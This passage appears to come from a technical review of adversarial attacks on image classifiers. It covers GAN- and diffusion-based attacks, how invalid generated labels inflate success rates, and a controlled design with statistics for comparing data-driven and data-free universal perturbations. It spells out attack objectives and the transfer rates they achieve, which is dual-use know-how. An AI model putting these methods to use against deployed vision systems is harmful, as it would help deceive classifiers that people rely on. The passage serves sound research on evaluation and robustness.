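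### Building a picture from scratch

The attack by Song and colleagues starts with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A generator produces pictures, and a second network learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training improves both until the generated pictures look realistic. The generator $g(z, y)$ takes random numbers $z$ and an intended label $y$, so different values of $z$ with $y = 7$ should give differently drawn sevens.

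To find a seven that the attacked classifier labels as a 3, the attacker draws a random starting point $z^0$ and adjusts $z$ to minimise

$$-\log f(3 \mid g(z,7)) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\left(|z_i - z_i^0| - r,\; 0\right) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log c(7 \mid g(z,7))$$

Here $f(3 \mid \cdot)$ is the probability that the attacked classifier gives to 3. The middle term penalises each of the $m$ numbers in $z$ for moving more than $r$ from its starting value, because otherwise every search might end at the same picture. The last term uses a separate classifier $c$, trained along with the GAN, to check that the picture still looks like a 7. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the terms. The parameters of both classifiers and the generator stay fixed during the search.

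To measure transfer to new models, Song and colleagues took images made to attack one digit classifier, kept those whose intended label people had confirmed, and tested them on five other classifiers. The five classifiers mislabelled 4.9% to 22.9% of these images, compared with 0.5% to 4.2% of ordinary test digits. When the attack could also add noise of up to 30% of the brightness range, the error rates rose to between 15.1% and 37.0%. The comparison doesn't include digits generated without an attack, so some of the errors may occur because generated digits differ from those the classifiers were trained on.

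In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) change the generator's parameters instead of searching for each $z$. They first train a GAN normally, then fine-tune it with an added loss that gets smaller the further the attacked classifier's score for the intended label falls below its highest score for another label. The generator can then produce each new attack in a single pass, which is 400 to 2,000 times faster than Song and colleagues' search.

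Training a generator to make realistic images conflicts with training it to fool a classifier. When Dunn and colleagues trained a GAN to do both from the start, the gradients for the two aims came to point in nearly opposite directions. Starting from a trained GAN reduced the conflict. They also used the fooling loss in only about 10% of the fine-tuning steps and designed it to flatten out once an image fooled the classifier, so that making the error more extreme barely lowered the loss. The method also worked with BigGAN, which generates ImageNet pictures, although a standard automatic score for image quality typically fell from 70 to 12.

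### Attacks that use diffusion models

Recent attacks mostly use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing a little of the noise at each step. *VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025) starts from noise and a text prompt, such as the name of an ImageNet category. After each step, it nudges the unfinished picture to make the attacked classifier more confident of a chosen wrong label, using momentum to smooth the nudges. To limit visible damage, it stops nudging once the classifier gives that label and resumes only if later steps undo the effect. The attack succeeds nearly 100% of the time on the classifier used to guide it.

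The same method can also start from a photograph, by running the diffusion process backwards to find the noise from which the model would rebuild it. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) use only photographs in *IDATA*. They go back 20 of 50 steps, alter the partly noisy version, and rebuild the picture. They then repeat this 20 times, each time adjusting the alteration to fool the source model while keeping the picture similar to the original. They let only broad structure change at the altered step, not fine detail, because they expect different networks to rely on broad structure in similar ways. The calculation can be reversed exactly, so the computer doesn't have to store every step, which cuts memory use from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes.

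Pan and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 pictures and 11 networks. With ResNet-50 as the source, the other ten mislabelled 62.7% of the attacked pictures on average. The best earlier diffusion attacks reached 60.9%. These networks mislabelled about 11% of the pictures before any attack. If all of those pictures stayed mislabelled, the attack made the networks mislabel about 58% of the pictures they had originally got right.

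Without a pixel budget, similarity to the original is harder to guarantee. Pan and colleagues use automatic measures of image quality. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, asked 346 people to rate how modified each picture looked. None of the six attacks, three based on colour changes and three on diffusion models, produced pictures that passed as unmodified. A picture can look modified and still match its original label, as when a photograph with odd colours plainly shows a dog. *SCOOTER* requires an adversarial example to look unmodified and to match its original label, and the model must have classified the original correctly. This definition covers altered pictures but not images built from scratch.

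### How invalid labels inflate success

A photograph of a dog almost certainly still shows a dog after a small perturbation, but an image generator may fail to produce what the attacker specified. If it produces a 1 when the attacker specified a 7, and the classifier labels the image a 1, the classifier is right. A program that compares the classifier's label with the intended one will still record a successful attack.

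If $h$ is the label that people give the image, the apparent success rate has two parts:

$$P(f \neq y) = P(f \neq y \text{ and } h = y) + P(f \neq y \text{ and } h \neq y)$$

An attack succeeds only if people confirm the image's intended label and the classifier gives it a different one. Suppose an attacker generates 1,000 images and people confirm the intended label for 800. The classifier gives a different label to 400 of those 800 and to 180 of the other 200. The apparent success rate is 58%, but only 40% of the images are valid attacks. The success rate among the confirmed images is 50%, and 69% of the images that seem to fool the classifier are valid attacks.

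Song and colleagues and Dunn and colleagues both start with images that the classifier has labelled differently from the intended label, then use human checks to measure how many of those images really show what was intended. An automatic count would put this share at 100%, because it assumes that every intended label is correct. Song and colleagues made 1,000 such images of each digit against each of two classifiers with guarantees against small perturbations. People confirmed the intended label for 86.6% of the images made against one classifier and 88.8% of those made against the other, but for the digit 1 they confirmed only 48.3% and 57.3%.

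Dunn and colleagues found that when their fine-tuned generator appeared to fool the classifier, people confirmed the label 80% of the time. Without fine-tuning, the generator fooled the classifier much less often, and people confirmed the label in only 66% of those cases, so about a third of the classifier's apparent errors there were probably the generator's mistakes.

Invalid images can also be mistaken for transfer to new models. Dunn and colleagues tested about 20,000 images made against one classifier on five others, and don't mention removing invalid ones. Four of the five disagreed with the intended label on 9.0% to 20.2% of the images. People had disagreed with it on about 20% of images made this way, so invalid images alone could account for nearly all of the apparent transfer to those four. The fifth classifier disagreed on 60.7%, which is too many for invalid images to explain.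 It may be bad at recognising generated digits, because it also disagreed on 48.0% of the images made against an unprotected network, which the other classifiers almost always labelled as intended.

Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues measured how often ResNet-50 gives generated pictures the wrong label with no attack at all. When they prompted the diffusion model for pictures of ImageNet categories, ResNet-50 gave the intended label to only 40%. If any other label counted as success, an attack that did nothing would succeed 60% of the time. Some prompts are ambiguous, since "black widow" can mean a spider or a comic-book character. They therefore dropped categories for which ResNet-50 mislabelled the generated picture, which left 466 of the 1,000. This raised the share of intended labels to 72%, so doing nothing would still succeed 28% of the time. The filter drops a category whether the picture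 was bad or ResNet-50 made a mistake, and it favours categories that are easy for ResNet-50. Having people check the pictures instead would avoid both problems.

### What counts as new, and what counts as data

A new input is a held-out photograph for a perturbation generator, as it is for a universal pattern, but a fresh draw of random numbers for an image generator. Dunn and colleagues' generator can be tested on fresh draws because it needs no further adjustment. Song and colleagues run a new search against the classifier for every draw, so each image is fitted to that classifier and none is held out. Pan and colleagues also run a new search for every photograph, so their results measure only transfer to new models. Success on fresh draws from Dunn and colleagues' generator still can't be compared directly with a fooling rate on photographs, because the test images are limited to those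 the generator can produce.

The table classifies these attacks under both readings of the claim, first by whether they were made using real inputs and then by whether a generative network produced them.

| Attack | Real pictures involved | Sorted by use of real inputs | Sorted by what produces the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern fitted directly to photographs | Photographs | Data-driven | Data-driven |
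| Poursaeed and colleagues | Photographs | Data-driven | Model-made |
| *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, paintings version | Paintings | Data-driven, with proxy data | Model-made |
| Generator trained on class impressions | None | Model-made | Model-made |
| Song and colleagues | The whole dataset, to train the GAN | Data-driven if training the GAN counts | Model-made |
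| Dunn and colleagues | Real digits, before and during fine-tuning | Data-driven | Model-made |
| Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues, starting from noise | Those used to train the diffusion model | Data-driven if that training counts | Model-made |
| Pan and colleagues | The attacked photograph and those used to train the diffusion model | Data-driven | Model-made |

Suppose a generator trained on a million photographs fools a model on 95% of new ones, while a pattern fitted directly to 10,000 photographs fools it on 90%. If "from a model" means that a generative network produced the attack, the result counts against the claim that attacks made from data transfer better. But if "from data" means that real inputs were used to make the attack, both attacks are from data and the result doesn't test the claim. To measure what the generator adds, an experimenter would have to train it and fit the pattern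 on the same photographs.

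## How to set up a fair comparison

Published attacks usually differ in several ways at once, so a higher fooling rate doesn't show whether the pictures, the loss or the number of steps caused it. Unmatched settings have made even closely related attacks look better than they are. Wang and colleagues reran dozens of attacks on individual pictures under identical settings and tested each on 13 models and defences. The VMI-FGSM attack succeeded 52.7% of the time on average, while two later attacks of the same type succeeded 36.3% and 39.9% of the time.

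Wang and colleagues recommend comparing attacks only with others of the same type. An experimenter can follow this recommendation and still compare data-driven attacks with data-free ones by using one method throughout and changing only its inputs.

### Change only the inputs

In the first round, the experimenter makes universal patterns from four input sources, keeping the loss, optimiser, perturbation budget, number of steps and input transformations the same for all four.

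| Input source | Pictures that carry the pattern during the search | Information about the real data |
|---|---|---|
| None | One plain grey picture | None |
| Matched noise | 10,000 noise pictures | Mean and spread of brightness |
| Proxy pictures | 10,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes | Photographs of a similar kind |
| Real pictures | 10,000 ImageNet photographs | Samples of the data itself |

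Some losses compare the model's output with and without the pattern, so the first source includes a grey picture to add the pattern to.

Weng and colleagues published the closest design. For their directly optimised patterns, they kept the optimiser the same, set the budget at 10 and made five passes over 20,000 pictures. They varied the loss and the source of the pictures, which was either ImageNet or COCO.

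An attacker using noise can generate new pictures at every step and never run out of distinct inputs, which would make the comparison with photographs unfair. To match the photographs, the experimenter generates 10,000 noise pictures once and reuses them. A separate run with fresh noise at every step would show how much this restriction weakens the data-free attack.

The same number of steps may suit one source better than another. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2023), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that attacks using momentum converged within 10 steps and could become less successful on other models with further steps. They gave most other types of attack 50 steps. They recommend plotting success against the number of steps, which shows whether an attack has stopped too early or gone on too long.

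For universal patterns, the experimenter can save each pattern at regular intervals and make two comparisons. The first uses the last pattern saved, and the second uses the saved pattern that does best on a separate set of tuning photographs. The first comparison matters because the noise and grey-picture attacks then use no photographs at any stage.

Many attacks rotate, resize or otherwise alter the inputs at each step, often averaging the gradient over several altered copies. Zhao and colleagues show that comparing attacks that use different numbers of copies can reverse their ranking. An attack that averaged over 20 noisy copies fooled ResNet-50 on 68.6% of pictures, while an older attack that used one resized copy fooled it on 65.4%. When both used 20 copies, the older attack reached 76.5%.

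Gu and colleagues report that random resizing and padding makes attacks on single pictures work better on other models but slightly worse on the source model, so the first round should use no transformations. A later round can apply the same transformations to every input source, but this may still favor some sources, since Lee and colleagues found that transformations helped with crops of the pattern but hurt with plain noise.

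Other settings, such as the step size, need equal tuning. In *S4ST* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), minor adjustments to the usual settings raised one existing attack's success rate from 22.4% to 36.6% and another's from 27.3% to 41.7%. *SORA* (2026), a study of methods for training networks to resist attacks, took the sensible precaution of spending at least as long tuning many of the rival methods as its own. Here, each input source could get the same 12 combinations of step size and batch size. With two losses, trying them on a single source model would take 96 preliminary patterns.

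### Repeat with a second loss

A loss may suit one source of inputs better than another. Weng and colleagues tested the margin loss, which lowers the score of a picture's original category until another category leads by a set amount. Directly optimised patterns made with this loss fooled their source models on 88.3% of pictures when made from ImageNet and 77.5% when made from COCO. With the cosine loss, the rates were 96.1% and 95.6%. An experiment would therefore suggest that ImageNet has an advantage of about 11 points if it used only the margin loss, but half a point if it used only the cosine loss.

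One possible reason is that, under the margin loss, a picture stops contributing to the search once another category scores far enough above the original one. COCO scenes often contain several objects, so the original category may have only a small lead, and many pictures may reach that point early. Noise pictures could have the same problem, since a network is unlikely to strongly favor any category for them.

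Both losses must work with all four sources, so neither can need correct labels. The cosine loss and GD-UAP's activation loss both qualify. If real pictures beat noise under both losses, the result is less likely to depend on the choice of loss. If the ranking reverses from one loss to the other, the experimenter should report the two results separately, because averaging them would hide the reversal.

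A further comparison can use whichever loss works best for each source on the tuning pictures, since an attacker would also choose the best loss for the inputs available. This shows which complete attack is stronger, whereas the comparison with a fixed loss measures what the inputs contribute.

### Keep four sets of pictures apart

The experiment uses four sets of pictures, each for a different purpose, and no picture should be in more than one set. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures in each of its thousand categories, which is enough for three of the four sets.

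| Purpose | Pictures |
|---|---|
| Training the attacked model | ImageNet's training set |
| Making the attack | 10,000 validation pictures, ten per category |
| Tuning and stopping the attack | 5,000 other validation pictures, five per category |
| Final testing | 10,000 other validation pictures, ten per category |

Most published studies make their patterns from ImageNet training pictures, which the attacked model has already learned from. Using validation pictures instead removes this overlap. The experimenter can then make a second set of patterns from 10,000 training pictures. Any difference between the two sets shows what an attacker gains from having the model's own training pictures instead of similar ones. (The developers of a public model may have used the validation set to choose its settings. Avoiding that smaller overlap would mean training the models from scratch.)

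Separate sets can still contain nearly identical pictures, such as two shots of the same dog taken a second apart. To find them, the experimenter can use an image encoder such as CLIP to compare the test set with the others, then inspect the closest matches. The check should include the proxy pictures, since COCO and ImageNet both contain many photos from Flickr.

A few near-duplicates should have little effect on a test of universal patterns. Suppose 1% of the test pictures have a near-duplicate among those used to make the attack. If the pattern fools the model on all of that 1% and on 80% of the rest, the measured rate is 80.2% instead of 80%. The error would be larger for an attack fitted closely to a few pictures.

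Many of the objects labelled in COCO, such as zebras and bananas, are also ImageNet categories, so success with COCO doesn't show that unrelated photographs would work. To measure the effect of shared categories, an experimenter can divide ImageNet's categories into two halves, make patterns from each half, and test every pattern on new pictures from both. If patterns succeed on average 85% of the time on their own half and 82% on the other, sharing categories adds 3 percentage points. Testing both sets of patterns on both halves prevents an easier half from distorting the result.

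Information can also leak through tuning. Liu, Peng and colleagues point out that researchers often train attacks on the attacked model's own training or test data, and use feedback from the attacked models to design and tune many supposedly data-free attacks. By "data-free", they mean attacks that need no pictures beyond the one under attack, so these attacks would count as data-driven here.

They avoided such feedback by tuning their own attack on the source model alone. For each combination of settings, they attacked some pictures, then rotated, rescaled or recoloured the results and scored the settings by whether the attack still worked. Searching 100 combinations on 50 pictures took two and a quarter hours, and settings with higher scores generally did better on 14 other models. The 50 pictures came from the same set of 1,000 as their main tests, so anyone copying the method should use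 a separate set for tuning.

*SORA* warns that repeated tuning on a few standard datasets can gradually fit methods to the test data, even when researchers use proper validation sets. This can happen because researchers see the final scores and build on whichever designs did well. The experimenter should therefore fix the whole design in writing before testing and use the final test set only once.

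### Choose the test pictures

Each kind of new input needs its own test set. The 10,000 held-out validation pictures test transfer within the same distribution. ImageNetV2 is a slightly harder test, because researchers collected its pictures years later, following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. It also has 10,000 pictures in the same thousand categories.

Classifiers are less accurate on ImageNetV2, and uncertain predictions may be easier to change. A pattern's fooling rate could therefore be higher there even if the pattern transfers less well. The experimenter should compare the four input sources within each test set rather than one pattern's rates across test sets.

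The third set should come from a collection that resembles neither ImageNet nor COCO, such as paintings. If it contained everyday scenes, the patterns made from COCO would have an advantage because COCO contains similar pictures. Measuring the fooling rate doesn't require correct labels, so the test works even for paintings of things outside ImageNet's categories.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) recommends using only pictures that every system in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack. Otherwise, errors a system already makes can be counted as successful attacks. Zhao and colleagues chose pictures that four ordinary networks classified correctly, but they also tested attacks on networks trained to resist them. Projected gradient descent seemed to succeed on 22.1% of the pictures against one of these networks, but that network mislabelled 22.2%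 of them without any attack.

The fooling rate counts only changed labels, so it avoids this error. Restricting the test to pictures that every model gets right would leave mostly easy ones, which don't represent new inputs in general. The main analysis should therefore use all the test pictures, with the restricted set as a check on whether the ranking holds.

### Choose the models and the budget

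The design has seven attacked models, five of which also serve as source models. Each pattern is therefore tested on its own source model and six others. The experimenter should report the source-model results separately from the rest, because only they isolate transfer to new inputs. The two models that never serve as sources provide the cleanest test of transfer to new models, as long as they are not used for tuning.

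The seven models should come from different families, because patterns made on one VGG network transfer unusually well to another. Wang and colleagues used four convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences.

At least one source model should be defended against attacks. According to *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), benchmarks that use only undefended source models underestimate transfer attacks. When the attacker could also choose a defended source, the expected loss of accuracy was 3.73 times as large on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 times as large on ImageNet.

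*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also suggests testing transfer between two models with the same architecture, only one of which was trained to resist attacks. This helps separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training. Suitable source models would be VGG-16, Inception-v3, a vision transformer, and ResNet-50 both with and without this training. DenseNet-121 and another type of transformer could be added for testing.

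The experiment's report should identify the exact trained copy of each model. Wang and colleagues note that newer public versions of the ResNet networks are more robust than older ones because their developers trained them on more heavily altered pictures, and they recommend using the newer versions. They also recommend saving attacked pictures as ordinary image files before testing. A calculated pattern might raise a pixel's brightness by 3.7, but a standard file stores only whole numbers from 0 to 255. PNG preserves these numbers exactly, while JPEG compression alters them and may weaken the pattern, so JPEG should be tested separately.

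A perturbation budget of 10 makes the results comparable with most earlier work on universal patterns, but the experimenter should also test a smaller one. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* uses a budget of 4 for its main test of attacks on single pictures, because a larger perturbation may succeed just by damaging the picture. A smaller budget also keeps strong attacks from all scoring close to 100%.

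The test can also be too hard. The same study found that most attacks almost never produced a particular wrong label with a budget of 4, so it uses a budget of 16 for that task. For universal patterns, a pilot run on the tuning pictures can identify a budget at which fooling rates are well below 100% and well above those of random noise.

### Add controls

The first control is random noise, which shows how many labels change under any disturbance of a given size. Noise with the same budget (the limit on each value) can still be smaller than an optimised pattern. With a limit of 10, an optimised pattern whose values are mostly close to −10 or 10 has a root mean square close to 10, while noise drawn evenly from between −10 and 10 has a root mean square of only 5.8.

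A better control is to shuffle the pattern's own pixels, which keeps their values but changes their arrangement. If the original fools a model on 80% of pictures and the shuffled version on 12%, the arrangement accounts for most of the effect. Shuffling also destroys any regular texture, and Zhang, Benz and colleagues found that even a plain checkerboard disrupts classifiers much more than noise does. It would therefore help to test a checkerboard with the same budget too.

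Another control uses images from an unrelated dataset, such as chest X-rays. Like photographs, X-rays have smooth areas and edges, but they show nothing in ImageNet's categories. If patterns made from X-rays work as well as those made from ImageNet, the attack needs structured images, but they don't have to resemble the ImageNet data. The source model must still be an ImageNet classifier, whereas the earlier X-ray experiment used ChexNet.

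The last control is a series of patterns made from 0, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 real pictures, with matched noise used for the zero case. Each larger set should include all the pictures in the smaller ones, so each step only adds pictures. The series shows how many real pictures an attacker needs to beat the data-free attack. That number could be low, since Weng and colleagues report high fooling rates on ResNet-50 with only 100 pictures.

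Every pattern in the series should get the same number of updates. Otherwise, differences between the patterns would mostly reflect how long each search ran. With batches of 10, one pass through 10,000 pictures gives 1,000 updates, so a pattern made from 10 pictures needs 1,000 passes to match.

### Include generators on equal terms

To include a generator, the experimenter should start with one that outputs a single universal pattern, and train it on the same 10,000 photographs as the directly optimised pattern, with the same loss and budget. A second generator can then produce a separate perturbation for each picture. Starting with the second generator would mix the effect of using a generator with the effect of adapting to each picture.

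A generator already trained on millions of pictures doesn't meet the condition of equal data. The experimenter can retrain it on the 10,000 photographs or report its results separately, along with the size of its original training set.

The attacks being compared should also use the same amount of computation. *RobustBlack* (2024) measures computation by the number of times an attack calls a model for each input. This works for attacks computed one picture at a time, but a finished universal pattern or generator needs no further calls to the source model, so this measure would miss the computation used to make it. The experimenter should instead count the calls used to make the attack. For example, an attack made with 1,000 updates and batches of 10 puts 10,000 pictures through the source model. Making a generator with the same number of calls takes longer because the computer must also run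 and adjust the generator, so the experimenter should report the running time too.

Attack methods can differ greatly in how much training time they need. Liu, Peng and colleagues report that one generator method needs 50,000 pictures and about 10 hours of training for each target label. Their own attack works on each picture separately and takes about 1.45 seconds per picture. If the timings are comparable, the generator saves time only when an attacker gives more than about 25,000 pictures the same wrong label.

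A generator may still be undertrained when computation is equal, so a plot of success against model calls is as useful for generators as it is for direct optimisation. The training budget also needs tuning. Zhao and colleagues trained generators with budgets from 4 to 32, tested them all with a budget of 16, and found that success varied by about 25 points. Training budgets of 8 to 16 worked best whatever the test budget, so matching the two isn't always the best choice.

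Perturbations with the same budget can also differ in how visible they are. Zhao and colleagues asked 10 graduate students to judge 3,000 pairs of attacked pictures, all with a budget of 16, and the pictures attacked by generators had the worst visual quality. The pairs came from only 10 original photographs, so the size of the difference might differ for other photographs. Reporting each perturbation's root mean square as well as its budget would reveal some of these differences without a human study.

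For attacks with no limit on distance, people still need to check that each image matches its intended label, without knowing which attack produced it. The sample should also include unattacked images from the same generator, mixed in at random, to show how often the generator fails on its own. Asking people about visual quality, as Zhao and colleagues did, doesn't confirm that the label is right.

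### The size of one design

The main comparison has 4 input sources, 2 losses, 5 source models and 5 runs of each combination:

$$4 \times 2 \times 5 \times 5 = 200 \text{ perturbations}$$

Testing each perturbation on 7 models with 10,000 pictures takes

$$200 \times 7 \times 10{,}000 = 14{,}000{,}000 \text{ predictions}$$

Of these predictions, 2 million come from testing patterns on their own source model, 8 million from testing them on the other four source models, and 4 million from testing them on the two models that are never used as sources. Calculating the fooling rate also requires each model's labels for the clean pictures, which adds only 70,000 predictions.

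Each run should start from a new random pattern and, where the source allows, use a new draw of pictures or noise. Zhao and colleagues repeated their experiments five times and found standard deviations of at most 1.3 percentage points, with 16 of the 23 attacks giving identical results every time. But most of those attacks worked on one picture at a time, so the repeats are weak evidence of how much a universal pattern depends on the pictures used to make it.

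Three more sample sizes in the series add 150 perturbations and the wrong-dataset control adds 50, which brings the total to 400. Testing them all on the three test sets takes 84 million predictions, or about 23 hours at an assumed 1,000 predictions a second. Shafahi and colleagues needed 482 seconds to make one GoogLeNet perturbation, and at that rate making 400 would take about 54 hours. These estimates exclude shuffled perturbations, generators and a second budget.

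An experimenter who can't do all of this should cut the number of test pictures before cutting the number of runs. With 2,500 pictures instead of 10,000, the standard error of an 80% fooling rate rises only from 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points. With a single run, the experimenter couldn't tell whether a higher fooling rate came from a better source of inputs or from a lucky pattern.

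## How to score and analyse the results

The main comparison produces 14 million predicted labels. The experimenter has to decide what counts as success before looking at them, because different measures can rank the same two attacks differently.

### Four ways to count success

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 700 of 1,000 test pictures, none of which shows a sea lion. Attacks A and B each add one pattern to all 1,000 pictures.

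| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels that change | 560 | 525 |
| Wrong labels that change | 150 | 270 |
| Wrong labels that become correct | 10 | 20 |
| Pictures labelled "sea lion", the attacker's chosen category | 120 | 400 |
| **Fooling rate** | 71% | 79.5% |
| **Accuracy lost** | 55 points | 50.5 points |
| **Success among pictures first classified correctly** | 80% | 75% |
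| **Targeted success** | 12% | 40% |

B has the higher fooling rate because it changes many labels that were already wrong, but A lowers the classifier's accuracy more. For a single model, accuracy lost and the success rate on correctly classified pictures will usually rank two attacks the same way. They can rank them differently only if one attack corrects many more errors than the other. Averages over several models can also disagree, because an average of accuracy lost gives more weight to accurate models. If an attack makes a model mislabel 80% of the pictures it had got right, the model's accuracy falls by 72 points if it was 90%, but by only 48 points if it was 60%.

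*SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar-image classifiers, uses "fooling rate" to mean the share of images classified correctly before the attack on which the attack succeeds. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) calls the same quantity the attack success rate.

The fooling rate is the better main measure for the claim about new inputs because it can be calculated without correct labels. The success rate among correctly classified pictures is a useful check on the ranking.

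Some studies that test attacks on new models, such as *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020), also report the share of examples fooling the source model that fool a new model too. This share can be higher for the weaker attack. Suppose one attack fools the source model on 900 pictures and a new model on 450 of them, while a second attack fools the source model on 400 pictures and the new model on 280 of them. The second attack has the higher share, 70% against 50%, but the first fools the new model on more pictures if neither attack fools it on any others.

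Of these measures, only targeted success depends on which wrong label the model gives. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) points out that many studies of transfer ignore this. A change from one breed of dog to another counts as much as a change from a dog to a truck. An experimenter can check whether this matters by merging similar categories and counting only changes between the merged groups.

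An attack's success is also a poor predictor of how visible it is. In tests on medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found only weak correlations between success and either the size of the perturbation or the quality of the attacked image.

### When the measure decides whether data help

Mopuri and colleagues found that using real pictures instead of noise made an attack stronger on some measures and weaker on others. They attacked Monodepth, a network that estimates the distance to whatever each pixel shows. They used GD-UAP to make one pattern with noise and another with 10,000 pictures from KITTI, the collection of driving scenes the network was trained on. The table gives results for the ResNet-50 version of Monodepth.

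| Measure | No attack | Pattern made with noise | Pattern made with real pictures | More damaging pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared relative error | 1.15 | 3.29 | 10.28 | Real pictures |
| Root mean square error | 5.55 | 9.06 | 10.98 | Real pictures |
| Root mean square error of the logarithm of distance | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.40 | Noise |
| Pixels within a tight tolerance of the true distance | 82.9% | 46.0% | 70.8% | Noise |

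Mopuri and colleagues infer that the pattern made with real pictures causes errors at fewer pixels than the pattern made with noise, but that those errors are larger. The pattern made with real pictures often made the network miss a nearby object and report a very large distance there.

The choice of error measure can change how patterns rank. In a picture with ten pixels, a pattern that shifts five of the estimates by 2 metres gives a root mean square error of 1.4 metres, while one that shifts a single estimate by 10 metres gives 3.2 metres. But if the score is the share of pixels shifted by more than a tolerance of 1 metre, the first pattern scores higher, with half the pixels compared to a tenth.

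To compare attacks across tasks, Mopuri and colleagues define a generalised fooling rate:

$$GFR(M) = \frac{R - M(\hat{y}_\delta, \hat{y})}{R}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the network's output for the clean picture, $\hat{y}_\delta$ is its output for the attacked one, and $M$ measures how well they agree, up to a maximum of $R$. For a classifier, this is the ordinary fooling rate if $M$ is the share of matching labels. For Monodepth, with the tight tolerance as the measure, the rate was 47.6% for noise and 24.3% for real pictures. On a second, VGG-based version of the network, the rates were almost equal (22.7% and 21.3%).

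The right measure depends on the use. For a car that must not hit anything, failing to detect one nearby object may be worse than making many small errors. The experimenter has to choose the measure before seeing the results, because choosing it afterwards would make it possible to report either ranking.

### Two attacks on the same pictures

Suppose an experimenter tests one data-driven pattern and one data-free pattern on the same 2,000 held-out pictures.

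| | Data-free pattern fools the model | Data-free pattern fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Data-driven pattern fools the model** | 1,300 | 220 |
| **Data-driven pattern fails** | 140 | 340 |

The data-driven pattern fools the model on 1,520 pictures, or 76%, and the data-free pattern on 1,440, or 72%. The 4-point difference comes entirely from the 360 pictures on which only one pattern works. If the two patterns were equally good on pictures of this kind, each should be the one that works on about half of the 360.

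McNemar's test checks whether the split is too uneven to be chance. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) explains it for two classifiers tested on the same data, and the calculation is the same for two attacks. Let $b$ be the number of pictures on which only the data-driven pattern works and $c$ the number on which only the data-free one does:

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{220-140}{\sqrt{360}} \approx 4.2$$

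A value this far from zero would occur by chance about once in 40,000 tests. The 95% interval for the difference between the two rates, with $n$ the number of pictures, is

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

which gives 4 points plus or minus 1.9, or about 2.1 to 5.9 points.

Using the same pictures for both attacks makes the interval narrower. With a separate random set of 2,000 pictures for each pattern, the interval would run from 1.3 to 6.7 points, and each set would need about 4,300 pictures to match the paired test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the narrower interval a "free" gain because it requires no extra data. The gain occurs when both attacks tend to succeed on the same pictures, so that a set with many easy pictures raises both rates together.

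The calculation assumes that the pictures are independent. If they are related, the true uncertainty can be much larger than the calculated one. Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one test of language models. Several frames from the same video would cause the same problem here. Treating each group as the unit when calculating the standard error corrects for this.

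### Why one pattern per method is not enough

McNemar's test compares two finished patterns, but the claim is about methods, whose patterns differ from run to run. Suppose the fooling rates of separately made patterns vary with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1.5 points for both methods. With $m$ patterns per method, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2}{m}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}$$

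With one pattern per method this is 2.1 points, which leaves an uncertainty of about 4.2 points either way, so the observed advantage of 4 points could come from a lucky pattern. Adding the uncertainty from the 2,000 pictures raises the total uncertainty to about 4.6 points, and using 10,000 pictures would only reduce it to about 4.2.

The experimenter can't estimate $\sigma$ from one pattern and has to get it from another source. With several patterns per method, the experimenter can estimate $\sigma$ from the results, but the interval must allow for the error in that estimate. The table uses Student's t distribution for this, with an assumed estimate of 1.5.

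| Patterns per method | Uncertainty from variation between runs |
|---|---|
| 2 | ±6.5 points |
| 3 | ±3.4 points |
| 5 | ±2.2 points |
| 10 | ±1.4 points |
| 20 | ±1.0 point |

Two patterns per method give a wider interval than the one based on a borrowed $\sigma$, because two results give a very poor estimate of how much results vary. With five per method and an average difference of 4 points, the interval would be 1.8 to 6.2. This would show that the data-driven method is better, but not that its advantage is at least 3 points.

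Testing five patterns on 2,000 pictures produces 10,000 outcomes per method, but these outcomes are not independent. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) simulated what happens when an analysis ignores variation between training runs. When this variation was large, intervals that should have contained the true difference 95% of the time did so only about 53% of the time. Adding runs didn't help, because it narrowed the intervals without accounting for how much the runs differed.

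Their alternative resamples both the runs and the test items. In the same difficult case, its intervals contained the true difference 83.5% of the time with two runs per method, and 94% to 95% of the time with five to eight runs.

### How much published attacks vary

Lee and colleagues made patterns five times with each of several methods. The standard deviation ranged from 0.04 to 2.07 points on the source model and reached 2.55 on other models. The assumed 1.5 points is therefore realistic but towards the high end. The variation tended to be smaller when fooling rates were close to 100%, so an estimate from one network may not suit another.

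Some published differences are small even by this standard. On AlexNet, Zhang and colleagues report 97.2% for DM-UAP and 97.0% for gradient aggregation. If each figure comes from one pattern, and the patterns vary as little as Lee and colleagues' AT-UAP patterns on AlexNet (0.11 points), the uncertainty in this 0.2-point difference is still about 0.3 points either way.

Results also vary between training runs of the same generator. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) trained one generator with five random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, and measured the attacked models' remaining accuracy. It ranged from 56.8% to 57.4% on CIFAR-10, from 41.0% to 44.0% on ImageNet, and from 57.4% to 62.0% on aircraft pictures. Someone who saw only the CIFAR-10 results would greatly underestimate the variation on aircraft.

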